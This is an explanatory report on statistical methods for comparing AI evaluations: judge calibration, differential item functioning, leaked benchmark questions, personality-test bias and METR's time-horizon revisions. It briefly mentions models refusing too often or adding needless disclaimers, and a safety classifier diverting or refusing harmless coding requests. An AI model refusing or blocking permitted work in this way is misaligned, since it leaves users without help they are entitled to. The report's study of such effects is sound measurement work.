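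The term β₃ matters even if the grader never changes, because an intervention can alter how well the grader works. Suppose a grader passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones from a base model. Fine-tuning then makes bad answers sound more convincing, and the grader passes 40% of them. If the true share of good answers falls from 60% to 55%, the pass rate rises from 62% to 67.5%. Correcting both results with the base model's error rates makes the false improvement larger, from 60% to 68%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that sharing one calibration between models can reverse a comparison while the result appears very certain. To avoid this, the researcher needs human labels for some outputs from each condition.

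### Comparisons in system cards

AI companies face the same problem when they compare a new model with its predecessors. Anthropic makes these comparisons in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, using an automated behavioural audit. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a secondary summary of the method, one model plays the user and the surroundings in about 2,300 simulated sessions, and a separate grader scores the tested model on roughly 30 dimensions.

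Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, calls Opus 5 the company's most aligned model to date on this audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 placed Mythos 5.1 slightly behind Opus 5 but ahead of Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Both cards put Opus 5 above Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, which supports that ranking. But a change of grader can shift every score without changing the ranking, so the agreement doesn't justify subtracting a score in one card from a score in the other.

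That would require Anthropic to have used the same grader for both cards or rescored the older models' sessions. Rescoring saved sessions would correct for a new grader but not for a new model playing the user, because different questions can lead to different behaviour. If the model playing the user had also changed, Anthropic would have to run new sessions with the older models.

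## How can one tell that a test item works differently for different models?

If a fine-tuned model scores 8 points higher on a benchmark than its base model, it may have become better at what the benchmark tests, or a few questions may have become easier for another reason, such as appearing in the fine-tuning data. Psychometricians look for such questions by testing for differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF if it is harder or easier for one group than for another group of equal ability on what the test measures. A difference in success rates alone does not show DIF, because a more able group does better on almost every fair question.

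### Difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory describes each question by a curve that relates a test-taker's ability to the chance of a correct answer. In the common two-parameter model, that chance is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability. The difficulty *b* is the ability at which the chance of a right answer is 50%, and the discrimination *a* is how steeply that chance rises around that point. A third parameter, *c*, sets a minimum chance for questions that people can get right by guessing. Software estimates all of these from a table of right and wrong answers.

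DIF means the two groups have different curves for the same question. In uniform DIF, the same group has an advantage at every level of ability. In non-uniform DIF, the size or direction of the advantage depends on ability. The table compares a reference group's curve with two possible curves for another group.

| Ability | Reference group (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) | Uniform DIF (*a* = 1, *b* = 1) | Non-uniform DIF (*a* = 2, *b* = 0) |
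|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 12% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 88% |

A change in difficulty is like a shifted intercept in the factor model, and a change in discrimination is like an unequal loading.

### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure does not require estimating these curves. It uses the total test score as a stand-in for ability and compares people from the two groups who have the same total. Suppose 200 native and 200 non-native speakers take an arithmetic test with one wordy question. For simplicity, this example groups the total scores into three bands, though a psychologist would usually match on each exact total.

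| Total score | Native speakers (right, wrong) | Non-native speakers (right, wrong) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20, 20 | 30, 70 | 2.33 |
| Middle | 42, 18 | 30, 30 | 2.33 |
| High | 90, 10 | 32, 8 | 2.25 |

Overall, 76% of native speakers and 46% of non-native speakers answer correctly. Part of this gap comes from ability, because more of the native speakers are in the high band. If native speakers did only as well as non-native speakers with the same total score, 61% of them would answer correctly. So about half of the 30-point gap reflects ability, and the other half is specific to this question.

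The odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, and the odds ratio compares the two groups' odds within a band. To combine the bands, let *R* and *W* be the numbers of right and wrong answers, with 1 for native and 2 for non-native speakers, and let *N* be everyone in the band. The common odds ratio is

α = Σ(*R*₁*W*₂/*N*) / Σ(*W*₁*R*₂/*N*) = 25.64 / 11.07 = 2.32.

An α of 1 would mean no DIF. The significance test for α gives a χ² of 11.6, well above the 3.84 needed at the 5% level. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) converts α to its own scale with the formula Δ = −2.35 ln α, which gives −1.97 here. A negative Δ means the question is harder for the second group. An absolute value below 1 puts an item in class A (negligible DIF), one from 1 up to 1.5 in class B (moderate), and a higher one in class C (large). The wordy question is therefore in class C.

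*Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) expresses these limits as chances of success. If a person in the reference group has a 50% chance, an equally able person in the other group has a chance of about 39.5% at the limit of class B and 34.6% at the limit of class C. An item's class also depends on how accurately its DIF is estimated. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the rule for class C often misses DIF even in large samples.

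### Logistic regression

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure averages over the bands, so it can miss non-uniform DIF. If the weaker half of a group is at a disadvantage and the stronger half has an equal advantage, α will be close to 1. Logistic regression can detect this pattern. It models the logarithm of the odds of a right answer as

β₀ + β₁θ + β₂*G* + β₃θ*G*,

where θ is usually the standardised total score and *G* is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. A psychologist fits the model with and without the group terms and tests whether they improve the fit by more than chance would. If β₃ differs from zero, the DIF is non-uniform. If β₃ is zero but β₂ isn't, it is uniform. The non-uniform column in the first table has β₂ = 0 and β₃ = 1. For uniform DIF, 2.35 × β₂ puts the result on the ETS scale.

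As with tests of invariance, the result can depend on which classification rule is used. Cichrová and colleagues simulated tests under 1,008 combinations of sample size, test length and other conditions. With at least 500 people and a substantial uniform shift in an item, most methods classified the differential item functioning (DIF) as moderate or large. It still counted as negligible under a popular rule based on how much the group terms increase the regression's explained variance.

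The online tutorial *Differential Item Functioning* calls DIF a necessary but not sufficient condition for item bias, so a question that shows DIF may still be fair. If fine-tuning teaches a model geometry, geometry questions become easier for it relative to its total mathematics score, and a DIF test may flag them. That gain is real and belongs in a mathematics score. The test can find questions whose difficulty changed more than the rest, but a person has to find out why.

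### Purifying the matching score

The total score includes the suspect questions. If several of them favour the same group, people with equal totals are no longer equally able. Psychologists often respond by purifying the score. They test every question, remove the flagged ones from the total, match people on the new total, and repeat until the list of flagged questions stops changing.

Zwick found that purification raises detection rates when most of the DIF runs in one direction but can lower them when the DIF is balanced. In a balanced test the errors roughly cancel in the total, so removing questions mainly makes the matching score noisier. Zwick still recommends purification when nobody knows the likely pattern. Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013), in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*, likewise question the common assumption that purification always makes results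 more accurate.

Other methods, such as the one in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021), don't require the psychologist to name unaffected questions in advance. But they still need an assumption, usually that most questions are unaffected, to settle the ambiguity in choosing an anchor for the anxiety questionnaire.

### A leaked question

A benchmark question that has leaked into training data is a natural example of DIF. Suppose 40 older and 40 newer models all have total scores between 60% and 70%, and 20 of the older models and 30 of the newer ones answer one question correctly. The odds ratio is 1/3 and Δ is +2.58, which is class C in favour of the newer models. If the question was published between the two groups' training dates, a leak is a plausible explanation.

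A leak probably doesn't help all models equally. Suppose each newer model has a 50% chance of having memorised the answer and otherwise relies on its ability. A weak model's chance of success rises from 20% to 60%, and a strong model's from 80% to 90%. The odds of success rise sixfold for the weak model but only 2.25-fold for the strong one. In item response theory, this looks more like a higher guessing floor than a lower difficulty, so a researcher who compares only strong models may miss the leak.

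The method works less well when many questions have leaked. Suppose a benchmark has 40 equally hard questions, and the newer models get 50% of the clean ones right and 75% of the leaked ones. The table shows the approximate result of matching the newer models to older ones with the same total score. The correct values are +2.58 for every leaked question and 0 for every clean one.

| Questions leaked | Δ for leaked questions | Δ for clean questions |
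|---|---|---|
| 10 of 40 | +1.99 (class C) | −0.59 (class A) |
| 30 of 40 | +0.73 (class A) | −1.85 (class C) |

When 30 questions have leaked, they inflate the newer models' totals so much that the procedure matches these models to much more capable older ones. The clean questions then look unfairly hard for the newer models, and the procedure doesn't flag the leaked ones. Purification would make this worse by removing the ten clean questions and matching models on the leaked ones.

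### Too few models, and too many relatives

DIF tests were designed for large groups of people, and Cichrová and colleagues simulated samples of 100 to 10,000. Researchers comparing models often have far fewer models. With five models in each group, the most lopsided result is that all five newer models answer a question correctly and all five older ones fail. An exact test gives this a *p*-value of 0.008. If the benchmark has 200 questions, a simple correction for multiple testing requires *p* below 0.00025, so no question could be flagged.

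Models are also less independent than people. If a pretrained model has memorised a question, all the models fine-tuned from it may have inherited the answer. Didenko and colleagues cite a formula from survey sampling for the resulting loss of information. For families of *n* models with a pairwise correlation of ρ within each family, the variance of an average grows by a factor of 1 + ρ(*n* − 1). For 30 models in five families of six, with a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 3.5, so they provide about as much information as 9 independent models. They also warn that with panels of 11 to 20 models, tests designed to give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time.

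Running each model many times doesn't solve the problem. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire 30 times each. The main factor analysis used 15 runs per model, and Contreras weighted each run by 1/15 to keep the effective sample size at 25.

Even with enough models, forming the right groups is hard. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) points out that researchers usually don't know which models have seen a question. They can sort models by whether training ended before or after the benchmark's release, but the later models also tend to be more capable. Researchers use the total score to adjust for capability, but leaks distort that score too.

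Results can also depend heavily on how researchers match questions. *Know2Guess* (2026) compares accuracy on questions at high and low risk of having leaked. For Qwen3.5, the difference was +8.6 points when questions were matched by subject and −10.2 when they were matched by the benchmark's own zones. Matching on subject, zone and question type together left only ten questions in each set. The paper attributes these swings to differences in the mix of questions rather than to a stable effect of leaks.

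### Comparing a question with its own rewording

*Contamination Inflates Scores* gives each model two versions of every question, the published wording and a paraphrase that tests the same skill. This avoids the comparison between groups. A model that has the skill should do equally well on both versions, but one that memorised the published text should do better on the original.

This design also suits a comparison between one base model and one fine-tuned version, which is too few models for a DIF test. Suppose the base model gets 50% of the original questions and 48% of the paraphrases right, and the fine-tuned model gets 62% and 51%. The score rose by 12 points on the original questions but only 3 on the paraphrases. The other 9 points are specific to the published wording and probably come from memorisation. The base model is needed because the paraphrases may be slightly harder, as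 its 2-point gap suggests. The 9 points could still underestimate the effect of memorisation, since a model that memorised a question may recognise its paraphrase.

The contrast is more reliable for a whole benchmark than for one question, because rewording changes individual results even when nothing has leaked. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, measured such changes in a study of social bias. Ten open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters read short contexts, each followed by a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation. Kumar scored how strongly each model favoured the stereotype from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no preference. The changes in item scores had a standard deviation of 0.20 when Kumar reworded the English items and 0.21 when Kumar translated them into other languages. A shift in one item after translation is therefore weak evidence that language had an effect.

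### Prompts as groups

A new prompt can also change how individual questions work. The University of Washington dissertation *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* (2026) treats each prompt configuration, such as an order and format of the answer options, as a group. Its data come from five open-weight models under 6,005 configurations. Ordinary methods for detecting differential item functioning (DIF) compare a handful of groups with many members each, but this dataset has thousands of groups and only five models.

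The dissertation's framework, PrismEval, estimates an overall effect for each prompt variable, such as option order, rather than a separate difficulty for every question under every prompt. It treats differences specific to a question under a particular prompt as random deviations. If moving the right answer to last place makes all questions harder by a similar amount, the overall effect captures the change. A question that becomes much harder than the others under certain prompts has large deviations for those prompts.

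In PrismEval's results for the five models, scores depended strongly on the prompt, and some models were more sensitive to it than others. Only a small set of tasks had unusual shifts of their own, which the dissertation attributes to ambiguity in those tasks. Much of the prompt's effect is common to many questions, so removing a few bad ones would not make scores from different prompts comparable.

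The overall effects are harder to interpret because, as the dissertation notes, a prompt changes both the task's difficulty and the model's capability. If a prompt lowers the odds of success equally on every question, one can't tell from the answers alone how much of the drop comes from each, as with the uniform shift in the anxiety questionnaire.

### Languages as groups

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, studied the same problem in translated benchmarks. They tested about 100 open models, all under 20 billion parameters, on 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages and 400 general-knowledge questions in 7. They fitted item response models separately for each language and checked whether each question's properties stayed the same across languages.

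Difficulty was the most stable property across languages. When the mathematics problems were ranked by difficulty in each language, the rankings agreed at 0.54 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Rankings by discrimination, which is how well a problem separates strong from weak models, agreed at only about 0.18. A problem that discriminates well in English may therefore do so poorly in Telugu.

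Dhar's team explains in an appendix that it decided against a classical DIF test as its main method because such a test needs groups matched on ability. Language itself affects how well models perform, so it is unclear what it means for a model to have the same ability in English and Swahili. Comparing the rank order of the questions avoids this problem, because a uniform change in difficulty leaves the order unchanged.

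The team ran a differential item functioning (DIF) test that uses anchors instead of matched groups. The anchors were the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. The team used them to put each language on the English scale, then tested the remaining questions for shifts in difficulty.

| | Mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with significant DIF, average | 48.3% | 31.8% |
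| Range across languages | 34% to 63% | 21% to 69% |
| Average size of the shift in difficulty | 1.14 | 1.50 |

Across both benchmarks, the average shift changes the chance of a right answer by about 22 percentage points for a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty. Swahili had the highest rate of DIF on general knowledge and tied with Telugu for the highest on mathematics.

Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability belongs to particular questions and not to a language as a whole. Their test could hardly have shown otherwise, because if translation into Swahili made every question harder, the anchors would be harder too, and the method would record the change as lower ability in Swahili. The percentages may be too high, because the significance test doesn't account for relatedness among the models. They also find that science questions transfer better across languages,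 since the difficulty rankings of those questions agree better. The DIF rates weaken that finding, because science, technology and mathematics questions had the highest rate in the general-knowledge benchmark (45.1%) and the humanities had the lowest (23.5%).

It is also unclear how many of these questions would have shifted after a simple rewording in English. Kumar made this comparison for average scores, translating 362 English items into seven languages and also rewording them in English, mostly by translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back. Rewording typically changed a model's average by 0.008, which Kumar used as a noise floor, the difference to expect when the language stays the same.

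The models favoured stereotypes less in every other language than in English. The average score was 0.007 lower in Spanish, no more than the noise floor, and 0.030 lower in Hindi. All ten models received the same translations, so one odd translation could affect them all. Kumar therefore averaged over the models and tested whether the drop was consistent across items. The drop was clearly larger than the effect of rewording in Hindi, Korean and Swahili, but only marginally larger in Arabic, Chinese and French.

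Even a real drop doesn't show that the models are less biased in Hindi, because item scores were still about as far from neutral as in English. They followed a different pattern, so more of them cancelled out in the average. An item's English score correlated at 0.48 with its score after rewording, but at only 0.23 with its score after translation. Kumar also tested the procedure on shifts of known size. For a single model and language, it detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs but one of 0.02 in only 19%, so failing to detect a shift in one model is weak evidence that there was none.

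### Personality tests for people and models

Invariance fails more severely when researchers give models questionnaires designed for people. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) used a test with pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". They reversed the scores for the second kind of statement, so that a consistent person would score about the same on both, and used the difference between the two averages to measure the tendency to agree with everything.

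This difference averaged close to zero on a five-point scale among about a million people, but it was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's difference was higher than that of 89% of people, which isn't unusual enough to rule out chance. The models also answered a second questionnaire as 100 different characters. In people's answers to that questionnaire, the items form five clear groups, one for each personality trait. None of the models produced this pattern, so even configural invariance failed.

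Those models are now old, but Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found a similar problem in 56 models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. They compared answers to forward items, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, with answers to reverse items, such as "I keep my cool". If θ is a respondent's trait, *b* is their tendency to choose high numbers whatever the item, and *m* is the middle of the scale, the expected averages are

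forward = θ + *b* and reverse = 2*m* − θ + *b*.

Half the sum of the two averages, minus *m*, gives the bias *b*. Half their difference, plus *m*, gives the trait θ. On a scale from 1 to 5, someone who answers 4 to forward items and 2 to reverse items has a trait of 4 and no bias. A model that answers 4 to both has a trait of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1.

The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions and the bias moves them together, so their correlation ρ across respondents shows whether the trait or the bias varies more. Under this statistical model, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance between respondents. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models, so the bias share was 9% for people and 84% for models. Across five traits, it was 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models.

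The 81% to 90% figures describe how much of the difference between models is bias, not how much of any one model's answer is. The share can be high partly because the models differ little in the trait itself. Without the five models that gave the same answer to every item, the correlations still imply shares of about 78% to 87%, so the result doesn't depend on these extreme cases. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, but across the wider set of personality and risk tests they still showed more bias than the average person.

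The bias can make a poor test look reliable. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 tests of personality and risk-taking. On tests with few or no reverse items, the models' answers to different items agreed closely, which psychologists usually take as a sign that a test measures one coherent trait. On balanced tests, the agreement fell to about zero. Agreement between items correlated with the share of reverse items at −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

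Writing questions specifically for models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Contreras's questionnaire asks about behaviour such as refusing too often or adding unnecessary disclaimers. All five of its scales were highly consistent, with reliabilities of at least 0.93, but the models' self-descriptions correlated at only 0.09 on average with people's ratings of their behaviour. Only verbosity showed a noticeable correlation, at 0.40, and even that was uncertain with 25 models.

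In a before-and-after comparison, balanced items can reveal a shift that a DIF test would miss. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model agree more with every statement, by half a point. On a questionnaire with only forward items, this looks like a change in personality. With equal numbers of forward and reverse items, the shifts on the two kinds of item cancel in the trait score, and the half-point appears in the estimate of *b*.

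## How can benchmark results be compared when the tasks or the software change?

DIF tests compare groups that took the same test. But benchmark maintainers repair faulty tasks, replace the software that runs them, and add harder tasks when models have solved most of the old ones, so older and newer models take different tests. To compare these models, researchers need linking, which puts scores from two versions of a test on one scale.

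### Shared tasks and shared models

Suppose a researcher fits an item response model separately to each version of a benchmark. Each fit sets its own zero and unit from the models that took that version, so an ability of 0.5 on the new version is not the same as 0.5 on the old one. If some tasks appear in both versions, their difficulties show how to convert one scale into the other. The mean-sigma method uses the formula

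θ_old = *A*θ_new + *B*, with *A* = *s*_old / *s*_new and *B* = *m*_old − *A* *m*_new.

Here θ is a model's ability, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the shared tasks' difficulties on each scale.

| Shared task | Difficulty on the old scale | Difficulty on the new scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| Standard deviation | 1.12 | 0.56 |

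These numbers give *A* = 2 and *B* = 2, so a model with an ability of 0.5 on the new scale has an ability of 3 on the old one. The tasks look easier on the new scale only because more capable models took the new version.

The method assumes that the shared tasks have not changed. Suppose the maintainers repaired task 4 and made it easier, so that its new difficulty is −0.5 instead of 0. *A* then rises to 2.7 and the model's converted ability rises from 3 to 4.2, so this one repair adds 1.2 units to the apparent progress.

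A researcher can compare two versions of a benchmark that share no tasks by running the same models on both and using the same formula, with the models' abilities in place of the task difficulties. But once a company withdraws an old model, nobody can run it on the new version. The models still available are mostly recent and strong, so the researcher has to extrapolate the conversion to weak ones. Shared tasks help only to a limited extent, because their old difficulties still come from the old models' runs, often on old software.

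### METR's new task suite

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI agents can do, ran into most of these problems in January 2026, when it revised its estimates of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. METR fits the curve

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*))),

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. This resembles the two-parameter curve of item response theory, but METR takes each task's difficulty from human times instead of estimating it from the models' results. Human time therefore links different sets of tasks, since a new ten-hour task has a place on the scale before any model attempts it.

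Human completion time can link two task suites only if tasks that take humans the same time are about equally hard for models in both suites. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared human completion times with task difficulty for 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

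METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. Only 102 tasks stayed unchanged, less than half of the new suite. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

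METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out the others because some were no longer available, some would have needed large changes to the agent software, and some had been far from the frontier when they came out. The table shows the seven models for which the announcement lists both estimates.

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
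| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. As a result, the growth from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 59-fold on the new estimates, compared with 16-fold on the old ones.

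### Was it the tasks or the software?

METR ran three models on both sets of tasks with both kinds of software, which makes it possible to separate the two changes.

| Horizon in minutes | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks raised o3's horizon by 23% on the old software, Vivaria, and by 53% on the new software, Inspect. Moving from Vivaria to Inspect lowered the horizon by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. Together, the two changes raised it from 94 to 119 minutes. There is no single correct way to divide that rise between them, but the new tasks account for most or all of it whichever change is counted first.

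METR concludes that the tasks and random noise caused most of the changes, and the software a relatively small share. This fits o3 but not GPT-4o, since the tasks and the software each account for about half of GPT-4o's fall from 9.2 to 5 minutes. These estimates are rough, because the upper end of each of GPT-4o's confidence intervals is three to four times the lower end. A more sensitive test compared each model's scores task by task on the old suite, and found that GPT-4o and o3 both did significantly better on Vivaria than on Inspect. METR also ran two newer models on the old tasks with both kinds of software. With the move to Inspect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes and Opus 4.5 fell from 289 to 270.

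### Did progress get faster?

For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days. The growth rate therefore rose by 26%, from 365/165 = 2.21 doublings per year to 365/131 = 2.79. Over a year, the horizon would grow 4.6-fold at the old rate and 6.9-fold at the new one. METR describes the change as progress being "20% more rapid", but 20% is roughly the reduction in doubling time.

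*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the revision, contrasted the revision's faster estimates of AI progress with the old estimate of a doubling every seven months, and called the faster estimates the most relevant news for people who follow AI. But the seven-month figure covers 2019 to 2025, and METR's revision left it almost unchanged, at 196 days. METR had not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it used their old estimates in both versions of that trend.

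The mean-sigma formula shows how much of the apparent acceleration comes from the instrument. Measured in doublings, the horizons of the seven models in the table have a standard deviation of 1.96 on the old estimates and 2.49 on the new ones, so *A* is 0.79. One doubling on the new scale therefore equals about 0.79 of a doubling on the old scale. The new rate of 2.79 doublings a year converts to 2.20 on the old scale, which is practically the same as the old rate. The revision stretched the scale, and there is no sign here that the models had started to improve faster.

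The old rate was not necessarily right. METR considers the new suite an improvement and thinks its tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. METR also notes that the new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. As it acknowledges, this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and these two suites overlap substantially.

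The two GPT-4 versions produce most of the stretch. Without them, *A* is 0.94, and by the same calculation, most of the acceleration would appear to come from the models. METR measured a March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks, using the old software, while it still had access to the model. If it had lost access to both versions before then, the remaining five models would have given a misleading link.

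### A mistake in the analysis

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in the code that fits the curves. METR explained later that month that the code had penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow.

A shallower curve also moves the horizons of strong and weak models further apart. Suppose a strong model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks. If β is 1, the curve reaches 50% at 4 hours, but if β is 0.8, it reaches 50% at 5.7 hours. For a weak model that succeeds on 20% of one-hour tasks, the same change lowers the horizon from 15 minutes to 11. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less, although no model, task or agent software had changed. The January figures, including the 131 days, predate the correction, so they should not be combined with horizons that METR published after it.

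Other choices in the analysis mattered more as models approached the limit of what the task suite could measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR found that leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered this model's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Almost all of the drop came from a few AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

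Growth rates can be more robust than the horizons themselves, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number leaves the doubling time unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats the human times, and no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would stretch or compress the scale and could change the doubling time.

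### What can be compared with the November 2026 results?

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that models had nearly saturated even the expanded suite by February. In May, METR warned on the page where it posts its estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a new round of METR's evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

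A horizon measured with these tasks can't be compared directly with Opus 4.6's 12 hours, because the ratio would reflect both progress and the change in tasks. The older suite also could not confirm a horizon above 16 hours. A fair comparison needs older models' results on the new tasks.

Comparing doubling times makes sense only when the trends cover the same release dates and use the same tasks. In January, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. If a new suite gave 110 days, someone could cite that as evidence of acceleration or of a slowdown, depending on which earlier figure they chose. Press coverage adds to the confusion, as when Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot, whereas METR's own figure was about seven.

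Comparing models with people who did the same tasks requires no link to the earlier series. Newsroom America reports one such comparison, in which models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. These tasks have no counterpart in the earlier time-horizon series, so their results can't show whether models have improved since then, but they can serve as a baseline for later models.

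### How much depends on the agent software?

METR's move to Inspect changed scores moderately on average, but other software changes can have larger effects. The research organisation Epoch AI examined SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix problems in real code and tests check the result. Changing only the agent software moved the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The software determines which tools the model has and how its instructions are worded, so two companies' scores on this benchmark may differ by that much even for the same model.

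Scores also depend on how the evaluator connects to the model. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported that scores on another agent benchmark differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one. Epoch AI found that some suppliers of open models cut answers short or returned errors, and an evaluator who counts those as failures will underestimate the model.

A benchmark can also lose tasks without changing its name. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of technical difficulties. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500.

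Using the same agent software for every model makes the models easier to compare, but the software may work poorly with some of them. Epoch AI recommends standard software for comparing models and leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best models can do. METR tries each model on a small separate set of tasks to choose suitable software, then runs the main test. This resembles tuning a probe separately in each condition. The comparison is fair if METR searches for software in the same way for every model, but a later model may score higher partly because METR had better software to choose from.

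### One name, two models

The system behind a model's name can also change while the benchmark stays the same. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June as a public version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards. Classifiers screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts. Through the programming interface, which most evaluators used, Fable 5 refused them unless the evaluator chose to retry them on Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded a model switch only in a separate log entry, so an evaluator who looked only at the answers would miss it.

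The testing company Vals AI calculated scores both ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. About 38 of the 93 points came from Opus 4.8. The first score describes what users get with the fallback, and the second describes what they get without it. Neither measures how well Fable 5 would answer the flagged questions itself.

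Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, separated the tasks Fable 5 handled alone from those diverted to another model. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. With the diverted tasks included, its pass rate was 22.0%. Excluding the diverted tasks better reflects Fable 5's own ability, but it also removes the flagged subjects from the test. For a fair comparison, the other models then have to be scored on the same reduced set of tasks.

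Anthropic later withdrew Fable 5 and re-released it with a new cybersecurity classifier, which flagged harmless coding requests more often. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports the results on Mercor's benchmarks.

| | First release | Re-release |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, integration tasks | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| APEX-SWE, observability tasks | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% |

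Observability tasks involve finding faults from the records that running software produces. The large drop on these tasks fits Mercor's explanation that the new classifier diverted more debugging work to Opus 4.8. So does the almost unchanged result on APEX-Agents, which tests professional services. But the overall APEX-SWE score fell from about 65.5% to 54.8%, and Opus 4.8 scores 45.3%. If Opus 4.8 did as well on the diverted tasks as on the rest, the new classifier would have had to divert about half of all tasks to explain the whole drop. The share could be smaller if those tasks were unusually hard for Opus 4.8, or if switching models halfway through a task lowered the score further. Logs of which model answered each request would show how many tasks were diverted.

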